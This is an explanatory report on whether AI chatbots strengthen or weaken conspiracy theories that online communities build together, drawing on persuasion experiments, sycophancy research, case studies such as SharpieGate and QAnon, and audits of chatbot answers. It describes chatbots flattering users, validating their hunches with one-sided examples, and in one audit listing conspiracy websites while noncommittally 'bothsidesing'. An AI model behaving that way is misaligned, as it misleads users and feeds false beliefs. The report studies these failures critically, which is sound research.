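# Whether AI chatbots feed or dissolve the conspiracy theories that online communities build together

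## Conspiracy theories, chatbots and the two rival expectations

A conspiracy theory is a claim that powerful actors secretly coordinated to bring about an event, contrary to the publicly accepted account. Well-known examples are that NASA faked the Moon landings and that the US government carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. Members of online communities build many such theories together by gathering documents, photographs and oddities, connecting them, and sharing the result. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also been able to consult AI chatbots, which are programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language.

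Researchers have feared that chatbots will feed conspiracy theories and hoped that they will dissolve them. Experiments since 2024 have produced both effects, mostly with chatbots that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side.

### What counts as a conspiracy theory

In *What Are Conspiracy Theories?*, the psychologists Douglas and Sutton (2023) define a conspiracy theory as a belief that at least two actors worked together in secret towards some outcome, and that the public has a stake in knowing about it but does not know. A belief that friends are planning a surprise birthday party does not qualify, because nobody outside the party has a stake in it. The belief that Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, planned the September 11 attacks is a conspiracy theory, but the belief that al-Qaeda planned them in secret is not, because the public accepts that it did.

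The accepted account need not be the official one. Elected leaders sometimes promote conspiracy theories, as happened after the 2020 US presidential election. The accused also need not hold the power that a theory ascribes to them, since many theories target refugees or small religious minorities. Douglas and Sutton concede that their test leaves some cases unclear, because nobody can say exactly how many people must accept a claim before it becomes public knowledge.

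Some conspiracies are real. In June 1972 police caught operatives of President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign breaking into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate complex in Washington. Nixon tried to hide his administration's part in the break-in and resigned in August 1974. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "conspiracy" for cases like this one, which testimony and official documents confirm.

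Philosophers disagree about how much suspicion the label "conspiracy theory" should carry. *Conspiracy Theories* (Cassam, 2023) describes a neutral definition, under which a conspiracy theory is any explanation of an event that cites a conspiracy as an important cause. This definition includes the standard history of Watergate, and each theory has to be judged on its own evidence. Defenders of this view point out that some claims once dismissed as conspiracy theories later proved correct. Use of the label can also change while the facts are still unsettled. *Conspiracy Narratives as a Type of Social Myth* (2023) gives the example of the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, which many journalists and scientists at first called a conspiracy theory.

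Cassam prefers to define conspiracy theories critically, as typically speculative, convoluted, contrary to received wisdom, and the work of amateurs. They are also self-sealing, meaning believers read evidence against the theory as a false trail laid by the plotters. By contrast, the reporters who exposed Watergate had a well-placed source inside the government and gathered solid evidence by familiar methods. Cassam allows that one can start out suspicious of conspiracy theories as a class and still examine each on its merits. Most of the experimental researchers take roughly that position.

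Douglas and Sutton have reasons for their suspicion that do not depend on the definition. A secret plot leaves less evidence than a public decision, so a theory about one usually has less support. Large plots are also hard to keep secret. Grimes (2016) showed in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* that a theory becomes less credible as the number of alleged conspirators and the years of silence grow, since any one of them might talk or blunder. Douglas and Sutton argue that conspiracy theories as a class are therefore more likely to be false than other beliefs, though this does not make any particular theory false.

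*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how many popular conspiracy theories are true. The researchers asked American participants to name a conspiracy theory whose truth they were unsure about, then ran each theory through an AI fact-checking system with live access to the web. The system rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true. It can only draw on published sources, so it would probably give a low rating to a real plot that nobody had yet exposed. Still, very few of the theories that people bring to these experiments could plausibly turn out to be true, as Watergate did.

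### How a chatbot comes to answer as it does

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one piece at a time. *How should AI systems behave*, by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes the first stage of training, called pre-training, as learning to predict the next word of a sentence from a great deal of internet text. That text includes arguments that aircraft trails are a government spraying programme and explanations from atmospheric scientists of why they are condensation. A model that has learned to predict both can write either kind of text.

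The developer then narrows the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?*, the company used human demonstrations and preference comparisons. In a demonstration, a person writes the sort of answer the model should give. In a comparison, a person picks the better of alternative answers to the same question, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers now use other kinds of training as well, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* still describes the same broad order of pre-training followed by "post-training".

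After training, a company or researcher can still change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal, without changing the underlying model, by using a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions given before the user writes anything. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had participants guess the rule behind the number sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied further sequences that obeyed the rule. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", the chatbot would offer something like 8-10-12 under one system prompt, which fits the guess, and something like 2-8-14 under another, which obeys the true rule but breaks the guess.

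An experiment on chatbots therefore always partly tests the instructions they received. A chatbot's default behaviour is what it does for an ordinary user when nobody has told it to argue for or against anything. FitzGerald and colleagues tested this by asking seven chatbots questions in the voice of a casually curious user, adding no instructions of their own. Most of the persuasion experiments tell the chatbot which side to take, so they measure what it can do when instructed.

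Many people who worry about chatbots' default behaviour are thinking of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the common definition to Sharma and colleagues, who described responses that favour the user's beliefs over the truth. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, because the user may be right, as when a chatbot agrees that Nixon tried to cover up the Watergate affair.

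*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise excludes warmth, politeness and fitting empathy, but it widens the definition in another way, to include any affirmation that compromises independent judgement or appropriate correction, even if the chatbot makes no factual error. This matters for conspiracy theories because a chatbot asked about a suspicious death could list five true facts that favour the user's suspicion and leave out the facts that explain them.

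### The two expectations

The pessimistic expectation is that chatbots will feed conspiracy theories by helping people who are already looking for patterns. Conspiracy theories in Cassam's critical sense lack direct proof, so they rest on odd clues and anomalies that somebody has to connect. An agreeable and fluent chatbot could supply the connections. In the conference version of their study, FitzGerald and colleagues thought it likely that some users would turn to chatbots to gather material in support of conspiracist ideas.

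Search engines already help such users. A search for "caffeine health risks" returns different pages from a search for "caffeine health effects", and Batista and Griffiths point out that people rarely notice how their wording has tilted the results. But a search engine can only select from existing pages, while a chatbot composes new text. A user who asks a chatbot what connects two unrelated deaths may therefore receive a connection that nobody had proposed before.

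Batista and Griffiths explain why this could mislead even a careful person. Suppose a user has no bias or wish to believe, and weighs each new piece of evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. The user tells the chatbot a hunch, and the chatbot replies with examples chosen to fit it. If the user takes those examples for a fair sample of the world, each one raises the user's confidence, although none carries new information about whether the hunch is right.

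*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) takes the argument furthest. In its simulations, a perfectly rational user who talks at length with a validating chatbot can become confident of something outlandish. The simulations use a mathematical model of a user, so they don't show how often this happens in real conversations.

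The optimistic expectation runs against much earlier research. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) recounts that reviews of past experiments found corrections usually have modest effects on conspiracy beliefs, and that these effects often shrink or vanish among the most committed believers. Many scholars concluded that evidence was the wrong way to change these beliefs. *Just the Facts* suggests that earlier debunkers may have lacked the right evidence. Believers name a huge range of theories and have their own reasons for each, and even a well-informed person knows only a small part of the relevant evidence. Someone convinced by the way a particular building fell in 2001 gets little from a general lecture on trusting experts.

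A chatbot can draw on close to expert knowledge of almost all these subjects, and it can answer each specific reason the believer gives without losing patience. The idea became a serious prospect when the same three researchers reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that belief fell after such conversations.

Both expectations assume that users respond to what looks like evidence, but they differ over what kind of evidence the chatbot will provide. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also describe a third view, that people hold conspiracy theories mainly to signal loyalty to a group. If that view is right, evidence for or against a theory should not move believers very much, which would weaken both expectations.

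Both expectations could be true. The same model might supply missing links in a theory to one user and counterevidence to another, depending on the system prompt and how each user phrases the question. It is still unclear how often ordinary users get each kind of answer and how much each kind changes their beliefs.

### Private belief, public posting and the group's theory

"Moves them" could mean that a chatbot changes what a person privately believes, what that person posts, or what the community comes to believe. Nearly all the experiments have one person talk to one chatbot, and most measure only private belief.

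Costello, Pennycook and Rand measure belief in a conspiracy theory with a rating. Each participant describes a conspiracy theory in their own words and explains what makes it convincing, and a language model condenses the description into a single statement. Before and after the conversation with the chatbot, the participant marks on a slider how confident they are that the statement is true, where 0 means "definitely false", 50 "uncertain" and 100 "definitely true". This number is the participant's belief score, and the theory it refers to is the focal theory.

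Researchers report changes in the score in both points and percent, which can be confusing, especially because the slider itself runs from 0% to 100%. A participant who goes from 80 to 64 has dropped 16 points, or 20 percent of the starting score. For someone who started at 40, the same 16 points would be 40 percent. In one experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants' average score started at 55 and fell by 12.1 points, or 22 percent, after a chatbot argued against their theory.

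A participant who ends at 64 still thinks the theory is more likely true than false. An average can also hide differences between participants. If everyone starts at 80, an average fall of 16 points could mean that each person became a little less sure, or that one in five dropped to zero and the others did not move.

Douglas and Sutton conclude from the existing research that people's motives for sharing conspiracy theories differ from their motives for believing them. Some people share a theory to damage a political opponent or to sell something, without necessarily believing it. Others believe a theory but don't share it. In one study, French internet users asked to write in support of conspiracy theories about the 2015 *Charlie Hebdo* shooting feared social exclusion more than those asked to criticise the theories.

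Costello, Pelrine and colleagues have already found that chatbots can affect private belief and willingness to post differently. They had participants draft a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to a chatbot, and state how likely they were to share it. Chatbots that argued for the theory and chatbots that argued against it shifted private belief by similar amounts, but those that argued against it changed what people were willing to post far more. The researchers used mock posts because they did not think it ethical to have participants publish conspiracy theories, so the evidence is only about intentions.

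A group's shared theory is also distinct from its members' individual beliefs. Douglas and Sutton call it "deeply misleading" to treat conspiracy theories merely as beliefs that individuals hold. A theory also defines a community of people who see through the deception, in opposition to those who are still fooled, and gives its members a common identity and things to do together. Adding up members' belief scores would not measure these social functions. If every member who had begun to doubt left a forum, the remaining group could be more committed to the theory than before.

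Kate Starbird, a researcher at the University of Washington, has studied such groups for about fifteen years, including the crowds on Twitter who tried to work out what had happened after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings. In a keynote that Pistorius (2026) describes in *From online rumors to participatory disinformation*, Starbird argued that faulty frames mislead people, as false facts do. A frame is a prior story, such as "the election is rigged", through which people select and interpret evidence. Starbird and collaborators use the term participatory disinformation for the misleading campaigns that influential figures and ordinary, often sincere, people can build together on such a frame. A chatbot may persuade one member that a particular video shows nothing improper, but the other members will still have the frame and probably other videos.

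## How online communities build conspiracy theories together

### From a strange sight to a shared theory

Conspiracy theories about elections often start when a witness misreads something real. In the early hours of 4 November 2020, just after the US presidential election, poll workers were counting votes at the TCF Center in Detroit. Somebody outside filmed a man unloading a black case from a van and remarked that it looked like a lockbox for ballots. The case held a newscaster's camera equipment, but before that came out, a rumour spread quickly that fake ballots were arriving in the dark. Crowds came to the building and pounded on the windows. Security staff covered the glass to protect the poll workers and voters' private information, and people online read this as a cover-up.

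*New Election, Same Old Story* (Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues, 2026) uses the Detroit case to show how a crowd turns separate oddities into one story. The event was ambiguous because few people know what a night-time vote count normally looks like. People already had a frame for interpreting it, since Donald Trump and his allies had been saying for months that the election would be rigged. One person supplied a video, and others connected it with the hour, the crowds and the covered windows. Political influencers and organisers then helped merge this rumour with similar ones from other states into a broad theory of a stolen election. The rumour also helped create its own evidence, because it drew the crowd that led the staff to cover the windows.

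These researchers use "rumour" to mean an unofficial story that spreads through informal channels and may turn out true or false. In *10 Factors That Shape a Rumor's Capacity for Online Virality*, the Election Integrity Partnership lists uncertainty and "participatory potential" among the factors that help a rumour spread. Participatory potential is roughly how much a story lets its audience join in. The Detroit video had plenty of both, since anyone could study it for clues or go and look at the building.

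Communities rarely have to invent such stories from nothing. Prochaska and colleagues studied 568 rumours that circulated on Twitter around the 2020 and 2022 US elections and identified their recurring elements. Most combined an actor, an object and an action, such as election officials, suitcases of ballots and a cover-up. Some added a remedy, such as stopping the count. The same elements returned in 2024 and in early primaries in 2026. A person who sees an unfamiliar box near a polling station therefore already knows a story it would fit. However, the sample contains only rumours that had attracted attention, so it can't show how often people saw something odd and forgot about it.

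### Who does the work

Public discussion of online disinformation after 2016 focused on automated accounts ("bots") and paid impostors ("trolls"). Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019), in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, objected that this focus treats the crowd only as a target and overlooks its part in the manipulation. "Collaborative work" is a term from the study of how people cooperate through computers. It covers both paid jobs in an organisation and the looser efforts of strangers who build on each other's contributions without a manager, and sometimes without knowing whose purposes they serve. The researchers compared three operations with ties to the Russian government's information apparatus and found that the division of work between paid agents and sincere volunteers varied widely.

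The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran the most tightly organised of these campaigns. Supervisors gave employees lists of topics, and the employees worked in shifts, posting through more than 3,000 fake Twitter accounts, about half of them in English. Roughly 300 of the accounts posed as Black Lives Matter activists or as white conservatives, mostly from southern US states. These accounts wrote about a third of the agency's English-language tweets but received 85 percent of the retweets, about 18.5 million.

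The impostors did well because they joined communities that already existed. Their first tweets about Black Lives Matter came about 18 months after the movement began. On the conservative side, they repeatedly promoted members of an established activist network and retweeted one of them more than 1,140 times. They also fooled specialists in Starbird's laboratory, which had just published a study of the Black Lives Matter debate on Twitter when a list of the agency's accounts became public in November 2017. The researchers recognised several accounts from their own paper.

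Volunteers did far more of the work in the campaign against the White Helmets, a rescue group that treated victims of air strikes in rebel-held parts of Syria. The campaign accused the group of terrorism and of staging chemical attacks. Hostile accounts outnumbered friendly ones by about 40 percent and posted about three times as much. Most of the hostile accounts seem to have belonged to sincere activists, many of whom had come from anti-war or pro-Palestinian causes. When someone posted a tweet praising the White Helmets, an activist would quote it and tag a list of allies, who then all replied to the author. They could do this without orders, and newcomers could learn what to do by watching.

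Russian state media supported this community by interviewing its favourite journalists and publishing their work. A few original articles also reappeared, often word for word, on many websites with different political leanings. A reader who saw the same accusation on five sites could easily have thought it came from five separate sources. Starbird and colleagues call this campaign cultivated rather than orchestrated.

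Their last case is the closest to the communities this report mainly covers. After mass shootings and terrorist attacks, a group of Twitter users regularly claimed that actors had staged the event as a hoax, or that it was a "false flag", a real attack for which the authorities were framing the wrong people. The users needed no prompting from outside the group, and most appeared to be true believers.

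These users did argue about evidence. After the shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, several of them debated whether it had been a hoax or a false flag, and settled on the false flag because it fitted the emerging facts better. They were willing to swap one version of the theory for another, but did not consider that the news reports might be broadly right. Articles on "alternative news" websites then combined the scattered clues into a single narrative, which people could still find after the tweets had scrolled out of view. Many of the same sites carried dozens of other theories, about vaccines, the September 11 attacks or a flat Earth, so a visitor who came to read about one shooting could pick up suspicions about other subjects.

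Tweets and retweets record what people post but don't measure what they believe. Some influence operations may not even try to change beliefs. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, report that Russian campaigns now mostly try to change what people talk about. Researchers at Clemson University tracked fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. Someone who searches for such a story may believe it, doubt it or just be curious.

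Starbird and colleagues mention studies that found the Russian operation had only limited short-term effects on the online behaviour of users who saw it. They accept that the effects may have been small, but argue that a campaign can slowly change a community's habits and connections in ways that such studies would miss. This is plausible, though it makes the claim of a large effect very hard to test.

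### How a story about pens became evidence of fraud

In 2020 the main campaign was domestic. The story called SharpieGate shows how it worked. Researchers were collecting election tweets as the story spread, so they could follow it almost from the first post.

The claim that the 2020 election would be rigged came from Trump, who tweeted it in June and repeated it with his allies until November. His campaign invited supporters to join an "Army for Trump", told them how to serve as poll observers and gave them online forms for reporting problems. Many supporters therefore went to vote expecting to find fraud.

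On Election Day some voters noticed that the Sharpie felt-tip pens at their polling stations bled through the paper. This was harmless. Officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, preferred Sharpies because the ink dries quickly, and the ballots were designed for them. A voter in Chicago tweeted at 6:31 a.m. that the machine had trouble with a Sharpie-marked ballot, and nobody responded. In Arizona, one voter posted a photograph of a marked ballot with the question "Electioneering?" and got 19 retweets. Another advised people to bring their own pens. The county's election department explained publicly that the pens were fine, but few users shared the explanation.

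That evening an Arizona activist posted a Facebook video in which a woman said that officials were forcing people to use Sharpies and that this invalidated their votes. Later that night Fox News declared Joe Biden the winner in Arizona. Trump's supporters could now explain a surprising defeat by blaming the pens, and the tweets shifted from worry to accusation. Users retweeted or quoted one post containing the video more than 18,000 times. A woman in Arizona with few followers added that officials had handed out the pens on purpose to cancel votes, and nearly 9,000 people retweeted her. She tagged the White House press secretary and the chair of the state Republican Party to get their attention.

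Influential accounts picked up the story the next day. Matt Schlapp, a long-standing conservative operative, wrote that the pens were "apparently" invalidating ballots in Republican precincts and that the numbers could be huge. Ever larger accounts shared the story, including those of two of Trump's sons, and it drew more than 80,000 tweets in an hour and a half. In *A Spotlight on Rumors*, a February 2025 lecture, Starbird calls this step spotlighting. A large account picks out a small account's claim and shows it to millions, often as a question, so that the influencer doesn't have to answer for it if it proves false.

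National news outlets then published fact-checks, and the traffic fell. The Arizona woman read a correction on a local news site and deleted her tweets, but by then the story could spread without her. On 5 November the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo combined the pens in a single post with claims about late-night vote counts in Wisconsin and Michigan and leads that would vanish overnight. Eric Trump quoted the post, described it all as fraud and urged the FBI to act. Within days people had mostly stopped talking about Sharpies, but the pens remained one of the reasons given for believing that Biden had stolen the election.

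In a national poll in October 2021, 75 percent of Republicans said they believed Trump's claims that fraud had compromised the election. The poll can't show how much the claims about the pens contributed to that belief. By then, someone could have forgotten those claims and still believed the theory they had helped support.

Another story from the same week shows how an ordinary member can become an organiser. On 10 November 2020 a Twitter user with 86,000 followers wrote that somebody had stolen her mother's vote in Michigan. She asked followers who had changed their names to check whether they were still on the rolls under the old one, and reposted people who said they or someone they knew had found such a registration. Well-known activists joined in, and one activist's team produced a shared document with instructions for filing complaints. The claim spread through more than 140,000 tweets,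 and she gained nearly 30,000 followers in about 13 hours before Twitter suspended her. No evidence emerged that anyone had voted in her mother's former name.

In her lecture, Starbird compares this to improvised theatre. The performers have a theme but no script. They watch the audience's likes and comments, give it more of what it enjoys, and occasionally bring a spectator on stage. Leaders and followers therefore influence each other. Leaders set an expectation, followers look for things that meet it, and leaders present what they find back to them as proof. Starbird suggests that taking part also makes people feel empowered, which gives them a reason to stay that has little to do with the quality of the evidence.

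Her examples come mostly from Twitter and from the American right. She argues that this reflects a real imbalance, since Trump's supporters spread far more false claims about the 2020 election than his opponents did. Communities without a president to encourage them, such as Moon landing doubters, may work differently.

### Facts and frames

Starbird's team collected about ten million tweets after the Boston Marathon bombings of 2013. In the studies that followed, it found that Twitter users rarely corrected falsehoods and that rumours repeatedly spread faster than verified facts. The team had expected to find a "self-correcting crowd" that would quickly expose falsehoods.

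The team sorted the Boston rumours into several types. Some were honest attempts to identify the bombers, which led to accusations against innocent people. Others were made up to attract attention, such as a false report that a little girl had died running the race. In a third type, users claimed that Navy SEALs or other US government agents had planted the bombs. Starbird describes conspiracy theories like this one as a corrupted form of collective sensemaking, a group's effort to work out from partial evidence what an uncertain event means. In the corrupted form, the group has already settled on an explanation and looks for information that fits it.

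Her account builds on the data-frame theory from psychology. The facts that people have to hand suggest a frame, which they then use to decide which further facts matter and how these fit together. Either the facts or the frame can come first. Prochaska, Vera and colleagues (2024), in *Misleading Ourselves*, add that people trying to understand an unfolding event look for a plausible explanation, because they usually can't yet tell whether an explanation is accurate. This is sensible in an emergency, but it also leaves them open to anyone who has supplied a plausible story in advance.

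Frames can change without much effect on the theory. In the 2022 midterm elections, vote-counting machines in Maricopa County failed to read some ballots. As a routine remedy, officials told voters to put these in a separate slot, "Box 3", to be counted elsewhere. Some people online interpreted this as voter fraud, as they had with the pens. Others now made a different accusation, that officials were stopping conservatives from voting. Prochaska and colleagues noticed that Democrats remained the main villains in both accusations, with the government at fault and the media hiding the truth. They call this a deep story and suggest that it determines which frames a community will find acceptable. Their evidence is about 1,000 tweets from ten rumours that they chose themselves, so it illustrates the idea without showing how common the pattern is.

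Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron (2025), in *What is going on?*, tried to measure how evidence and frames combine. They coded 479 tweets, from a collection of 1.8 million about the same Arizona election, for the evidence each tweet offered and the interpretation it put on that evidence. They deliberately included the most quoted tweets and the comments people added to them.

Of the most quoted tweets, 82 percent offered some evidence, compared with 45 percent in a random sample. Nearly all the tweets about election administration, 94 percent, carried a frame, but only about 39 percent stated it explicitly, and influential accounts were less explicit than others. When a prominent user posted a video of a poll worker without drawing a conclusion, commenters routinely concluded that the election was badly run or crooked. About 17 percent of comments went further than the tweet they quoted, for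 instance by presenting disorganization as fraud, while 27 percent argued against the tweet.

The poll worker's video was largely accurate. A fact-checker who looked only at the original post would have found little to correct, because the misleading part was in the comments.

The video fits the point about faulty frames that Starbird made in the 2026 keynote Pistorius describes. She had already concluded in a 2023 essay, quoted in *frames for collective sensemaking*, that the answer to widespread misinformation is "not better facts, but better frames".

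Correcting facts might not be enough. A Trump supporter who accepts that Sharpies do not spoil ballots can conclude either that the election was fair or that the cheats must have used some other method. Someone who already expects fraud will find the second conclusion natural, and in November 2020 there were dozens of other stories to support it. On this account, a correction could substantially reduce belief in a particular claim while barely reducing the belief that the election was rigged.

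The case studies suggest that facts can still help. The Arizona woman withdrew her claim when she read a correction, and interest in the pens fell while the fact-checks were appearing, although it might have fallen anyway. Corrections also often fail because believers never see them. *Being Sensemakers* (Tomson, Starbird and colleagues, 2025) describes how a student in the project noticed a September 2024 post by Trump saying that Democrats would use the law on overseas voting to cheat. The team published a careful explanation about a week later, but the rumour still grew. Elon Musk posted about the law, and the Republican National Committee sued to block overseas ballots in Michigan and North Carolina. The explanation had gone out in a research centre's newsletter and on its website, which probably had few readers among the people spreading the rumour. A chatbot avoids this problem when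 it answers a believer's own question, and the debunking experiments test what facts can do once somebody is reading them.

"Better frames" are also harder to supply than they sound. Whether people should generally distrust election officials, or governments at war, is partly a political judgement, unlike the factual question of whether a Sharpie spoils a ballot. Sometimes distrust is right, as it was with Nixon. Starbird and colleagues admit to this difficulty in their own work. When an information operation promoted progressive values they shared, they began to doubt whether it was really a problem, or an operation at all.

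### QAnon and "doing your own research"

Some communities have made searching for evidence their main activity. QAnon formed in late 2017 around anonymous messages from "Q", who claimed to be a government insider and described a secret war between Trump and a ring of child-abusing elites. Many of Q's messages were cryptic hints and leading questions, so followers had to work out what the messages meant. Participants called "bakers" collected these "crumbs", searched for news reports and public records that seemed to match, and compiled the results for other followers.

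Alice Marwick and William Partin studied this work in *Constructing Alternative Facts* (2022) and called the result "populist expertise". The bakers rejected journalists and academics as authorities, but not research itself. They built a body of knowledge with its own specialists and standards of proof. Newcomers who asked for evidence would get a great deal of it. The study was a qualitative account of how the group worked and didn't measure how many readers of the bakers' compilations came to believe them.

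"Do your own research" is a common invitation in such groups, and it resembles ordinary advice on media literacy. Kevin Aslett and colleagues tested what happens when people follow it in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024). Across five experiments, they compared people's judgements of whether news articles were true, made with and without an online search, and used professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the correct answers. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles. In the first experiment, people encouraged to search were 19 percent more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true than those who were not.

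The researchers also recorded people's search results with a browser extension, and found that the harmful effect was concentrated among those who had received low-quality results. False stories are often about things that reliable outlets haven't covered, so a search for their distinctive words turns up mostly other sites repeating them. The White Helmets campaign created the same situation deliberately. Starbird and colleagues warned that by 2019, anyone who searched for the group's name was likely to find a large amount of hostile material.

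These experiments show that a person can check a claim in good faith and end up with a less accurate belief if the available material is unreliable enough. They measured what individuals believed about single articles, but didn't test what participants would post or what happens when a committed group searches together for months.

### The jobs a chatbot could take

Generative AI has already played a small part in a campaign of this kind. In late summer 2024, a Facebook user in Ohio voiced a false suspicion that immigrants had eaten a neighbour's missing cat. Influencers spread the story, and activists used AI to make pictures of Trump rescuing pets. Trump then repeated the claim in a televised debate. In Starbird's account, people used AI to illustrate a story they had already put together. Chatbots could play several other roles, most of which could either strengthen or weaken a theory.

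- It could find material. The Sharpie story needed photographs and personal accounts from polling stations, which a chatbot can't witness. But it could look up court filings, old news reports or the rules on ballots. The same search might also turn up the county's explanation of the pens.

- It could connect the material. Bartiromo's post joined the pens to vote counts in other states, and QAnon's bakers did this kind of work every day. A chatbot could propose links in seconds, or point out that two events have nothing to do with each other.

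- It could write the theory up. Websites did this for the theories about shootings, by turning scattered tweets into articles that people could share. Language models are plainly capable of it. Prochaska and colleagues had one of OpenAI's models read up to 1,000 tweets about each election rumour and summarise who was supposed to have done what. A believer could give a model the same pile of tweets and ask for a persuasive case.

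- It could judge between explanations. The users who debated whether the Orlando shooting was a hoax or a false flag might have asked a chatbot which fitted the evidence better. It could pick one of the two, and so accept their premise, or it could explain why both were wrong.

- It could encourage the theorist. Attention kept people going in these cases, but few of them got much of it. The woman who wrote about her mother's vote won tens of thousands of followers, while the voter in Chicago who tweeted about a Sharpie at 6:31 in the morning got no response at all. A chatbot would have replied at once, and could have gone on discussing the pen for as long as the voter liked.

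## What chatbots say when asked about conspiracy theories

Most people who ask a chatbot about a conspiracy theory use a consumer product that has no special instructions to debunk anything. Researchers audit these default answers by asking several chatbots prepared questions and grading the replies. In audits since 2024, chatbots have usually contradicted false theories, most reliably the famous ones. They have done worse with stories that are a few hours or days old and with questions that contain a small factual mistake. Researchers grade only the answers, so audits don't measure what readers went on to believe or post.

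### Questions about well-known theories

FitzGerald and colleagues asked the seven chatbots their casually curious questions in November 2024, and the companies have since replaced those models. Five of the nine theories they asked about were old ones, about aircraft trails, the Kennedy assassination, the September 11 attacks, Barack Obama's birthplace and a supposed plot to replace white populations. The other four were new at the time and included the claims that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton and that Donald Trump had staged the July 2024 attempt on his life.

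The seven systems were two versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, the search tool Perplexity, and two modes of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had a normal mode and a joking "Fun Mode", whose button xAI removed a month later. Some questions were neutral, such as why people think the attempt on Trump's life was staged. Others took the theory for granted, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

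The researchers checked every reply for ten features. They noted whether the chatbot described the theory, countered it with facts, pointed to verified sources or avoided the question. They also noted whether it showed empathy with the user, expressed disapproval, stayed non-committal, played down the seriousness of the theory, encouraged the user to look into it further, or engaged in "bothsidesing", which means presenting conspiracist claims as equal to well-sourced ones. A reply could have several of these features.

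All the chatbots tended to label the theories as conspiracy theories and respond with facts. Perplexity did this most consistently. Gemini often declined to answer, especially on politics, and responded to 36 questions with a stock reply suggesting a Google search.

Grok's Fun Mode was the outlier. When asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it joked that one might as well ask whether the universe has an edge, and added that there was "evidence of smoke". Asked about September 11, it said it had debunked the "inside job" theory, then listed websites that promote it. It warned that critics accused one site of misrepresenting facts and that mainstream engineers disputed the claims of another. FitzGerald and colleagues still say this helps spread the theory, because a curious user might not have found the sites alone. The audit can't show whether such a user would pay more attention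 to the links or to the warnings.

Nearly every chatbot gave lax answers about the Kennedy assassination. They described the theories at length, took no firm position and encouraged further reading, some of it by conspiracy theorists. One version of ChatGPT mentioned the CIA in its first sentence, before naming Lee Harvey Oswald, though it then explained that no concrete evidence implicated the agency. The researchers accept that some questions about the assassination remain open, but they object to the lax answers because people who believe one conspiracy theory are more inclined to believe others. That is a reason for concern, but the study did not measure how the answers affected readers' beliefs.

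The chatbots pushed back most firmly on racist theories. When the researchers asked about Israeli involvement in the September 11 attacks, even Fun Mode did not present both sides. The researchers infer that companies had built protections topic by topic, partly to avoid looking racist, and had neglected theories that seemed quaint or were too new. A simpler explanation also fits the results, which is that models can draw on far more written refutations of the claims about September 11 and Obama's birth certificate than of claims a few weeks old. An outside audit can't separate the two causes.

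The chatbots countered the theory slightly more often when the question was leading, in 78 percent of answers compared with 73 percent for neutral questions. They were non-committal in 14 percent of answers to leading questions and 18 percent of answers to neutral ones. The differences are small, but a chatbot that simply agreed with its user should have shown the opposite pattern. A leading question, like the one about the CIA, may make it easier for the model to recognise a familiar theory.

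However, each test consisted of a single question. A believer who gets an unwelcome answer can object, offer a video or ask again, and FitzGerald and colleagues expected that chatbots might respond differently to such pressure. Longer conversations give sycophancy more opportunity to affect the answers, so a good score on first answers is weak evidence of how a chatbot will respond later.

Later audits have included some longer exchanges. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested six models in more than 25,000 chats about antisemitic and extremist material and found large differences between them (ADL, 2026). Anthropic's Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57 and Grok 21, according to JNS, a Jewish news agency. Models earned more points for refusing an antisemitic request and explaining why. Tom's Guide, a technology site, reports that Grok had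 particular trouble keeping track of context over several turns. The scores combine many kinds of task and mostly concern hateful material, where companies have strong reasons to be careful, so they don't show how a curious person's conversation about the Moon landings would develop.

### Specific theories and general suspicion

A chatbot can reject a particular theory and still agree with the suspicion behind it. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, gave psychological questionnaires about conspiracy thinking to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Their ratings averaged 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public and 3.4 for statements that nothing happens by coincidence, but only 2.2 for statements about UFOs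 and aliens.

Corso and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to reject well-known, explicit theories but paid less attention to the general outlook behind them. But the general statements are also easier to agree with, since governments do keep secrets, and human respondents moderately agreed with them too. A model's questionnaire ratings also may not reflect how it would answer a worried user.

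The gap still matters for the groups Starbird and others have studied. If a chatbot corrected the claim about Sharpies but agreed that officials usually hide the truth, it would strengthen the frame behind the claim.

### Two tests from the summer of 2026

Two reports published in August 2026 seem to conflict on how far people can rely on current chatbots. One found them surprisingly good at rejecting propaganda, and the other listed dozens of serious mistakes.

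*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test by NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to the six chatbots most used in the United States, with web search available.

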